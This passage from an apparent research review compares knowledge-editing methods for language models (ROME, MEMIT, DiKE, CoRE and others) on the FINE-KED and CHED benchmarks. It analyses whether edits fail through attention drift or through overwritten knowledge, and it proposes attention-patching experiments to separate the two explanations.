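The factor in front shrinks the update in directions that would change $z_u$. If $M_3$ scales a direction by $\sigma$, the update in that direction shrinks to $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of its original size. For example, the update keeps its full size where $\sigma = 0$ and a tenth of it where $\sigma = 3$.

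The accompanying benchmark, FINE-KED, has 3,085 edits, each with one question about another attribute of the subject. After an edit that gives the politician Mitch McConnell a new father, for example, the model should still name his country of citizenship. The benchmark's relational locality score is the percentage of questions on which the correct answer is the model's top prediction:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT with extra facts | DiKE |
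|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 65.8 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-J | 87.6 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 80.9 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 70.6 |

DiKE recovers between a third and a half of what MEMIT loses. It also does better than a version of MEMIT that uses additional facts about the subject as constraints. Its edits succeed at least 97% of the time on all three models.

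ROME keeps half of these answers on GPT-J, although it scored only 11.9 on Wang and colleagues' Relation task, where the correct answer only has to be more probable than the new object. The most likely reason is that FINE-KED uses better-known facts, which should be harder for the new object to displace. The unedited GPT-J answers 87.6% of FINE-KED's questions correctly, but it gave the true object an average probability of only 8.8% on the Relation task.

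Zhang and colleagues also grouped the questions by how similar their relation is to the edited one. If related attributes overlap more, an edit should damage them more. With ROME on GPT-J, the loss is 33 points for the least similar relations, 38 for the middle group and 44 for the most similar. With MEMIT, the losses are 25, 32 and 30 points, so they don't rise steadily. Even a steady rise wouldn't favor overlap over drift, because similar relations should produce similar queries at the final token, and a vector that attracts too much attention on one question should then also do so on a similar one.

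Relational locality can't separate the two explanations either, because it doesn't record which wrong answer the model gives. If the model gave "New York" as the tower's color, that would point to leakage of the new object, through drift or strong content. A wrong color would suggest that the edit had overwritten the original color.

EVOKE's results for Llama-2-7B suggest that overwriting does occur. On questions about other attributes, the unedited model gives the right answer an average probability of 42.4%. After a MEMIT edit, the right answer averages 8.9% and the new object 39.1%. With LTI, the new object falls to 9.1%, but the right answer rises only to 10.9%. Most of the freed probability goes to other words. Some of these may be acceptable ways to begin an answer, but if the new object had merely crowded out the right answer, the right answer should have regained much more of its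 original probability.

More attention to "Tower" could hardly cause this loss by itself, since an intact vector there would still supply the right attribute. Drift might contribute by taking attention away from the words that state the relation, but damage to the vector at "Tower" is the simpler explanation. It also agrees with Wang and colleagues' own suggestion that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge.

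Entanglement comes closest of these diagnoses to competing with drift, because overwritten content would cause errors even if every attention weight stayed the same. DiKE's success doesn't show how much of the failure comes from overwritten content, because keeping $z_u$ stable could protect the attention keys as well as the content. During training, $z_u$ has to produce correct answers through the model's own attention heads, so it must preserve whatever lets those heads attend to the subject properly.

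### Distracting words in a preceding context

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* deals with reversion to the old fact, not with leakage of the new one. Suppose an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon. If a sentence about the iPhone precedes the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for", the edited model may still complete the prompt with "Apple".

The paper's benchmark, CHED, adds such sentences to 21,782 CounterFact edits. About half of the sentences contain a word that Wikidata, a database of facts, links to the subject, the old object or the new one, and the rest name one of these three directly. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new object and never mention the old one. The researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and with their own method, CoRE:

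| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Contains a word linked to the old object | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Names the old object | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Names the new object | 93.6 | 95.1 |

CoRE optimizes the target vector on prompts that follow such distracting text and adds a penalty on differences between contexts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\big\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\big\|^2 .$$

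Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden vector in layer $\ell$ after context $i$, $D$ is its length and $L$ is the number of layers. The penalty discourages a target vector whose effect depends on the preceding text.

The attention analysis measures how often the linked word gets more of the final token's attention than any other word in the preceding sentence. This happens clearly more often than the 21% or so expected by chance. CoRE lowers the rate for words linked to the old object and raises it for words linked to the new one. The analysis compares only words in the preceding sentence, so it doesn't cover attention to the edited subject. It also doesn't show that the change in attention causes the better answers, because the researchers never altered the attention weights directly.

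This work therefore neither supports nor contradicts drift as a cause of specificity failure, but it suggests a possible conflict between making an edit specific and making it robust to distracting context. A subject that draws more attention leaves less for a distracting word like "iPhone", so the drift that spreads "New York" to questions about color may also help the edit withstand distraction. A model edited with SADR might then return to "Paris" more often after a sentence about France. CoRE makes the edit's effect more uniform across contexts, which might make leakage worse. The published results provide little evidence on this. CoRE's specificity score is almost the same as MEMIT's (34.8 against 34.7), but it comes from CounterFact, whose standard specificity test uses prompts about other subjects. Testing SADR on CHED and CoRE on the Relation task would settle both points.

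### A test to separate the explanations

The published scores can't show which of SADR, LTI, CPA and DiKE works best, because ordinary ROME on GPT-J scores anywhere from 6.8 to 52.8 on other attributes of the subject, depending on the test. A fair comparison would apply all four fixes to the same facts in the same models, with questions that the unedited model answers correctly. It would also tune the methods so that they all made the new object equally probable on reworded prompts. Otherwise a method could score best just by making weaker edits.

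A ranking would not explain why the fixes work. To find out, the experimenters should record the attention weights on every test prompt. If LTI, CPA and DiKE all reduce drift, although none of them has a term for it, then overfitting, the shortcut and entanglement may well cause specificity failures by causing drift. If one of the fixes improves the answers without changing the drift, it must be correcting a separate fault.

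Less drift could also be a by-product of a better edit, so the experimenters would need to change the attention weights directly. They could patch the weights from a model edited with ordinary ROME into a model edited with LTI, on the same prompt. If the model again gave "New York" as the tower's color, preventing drift would be an important part of how LTI works. If little changed, LTI would work mainly because of the content of the vector.

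The reverse patch, with attention weights from the unedited model, would help to sort out the errors that remain after each fix. There are three informative outcomes on a question about the tower's color:

- "New York" becomes unlikely and the right color recovers, which points to drift.
- "New York" stays likely, which means that its content at "Tower" is strong enough to cause the error at normal attention. Overfitting or the shortcut would explain this.
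- "New York" becomes unlikely but the right color doesn't recover, which points to overwritten knowledge.

One edit could show a mixture of these, so the experimenters should report changes in log-odds for both answers. They should also patch all the layers above the edit, because with a window of only ten layers, drift in other layers could be mistaken for strong content.
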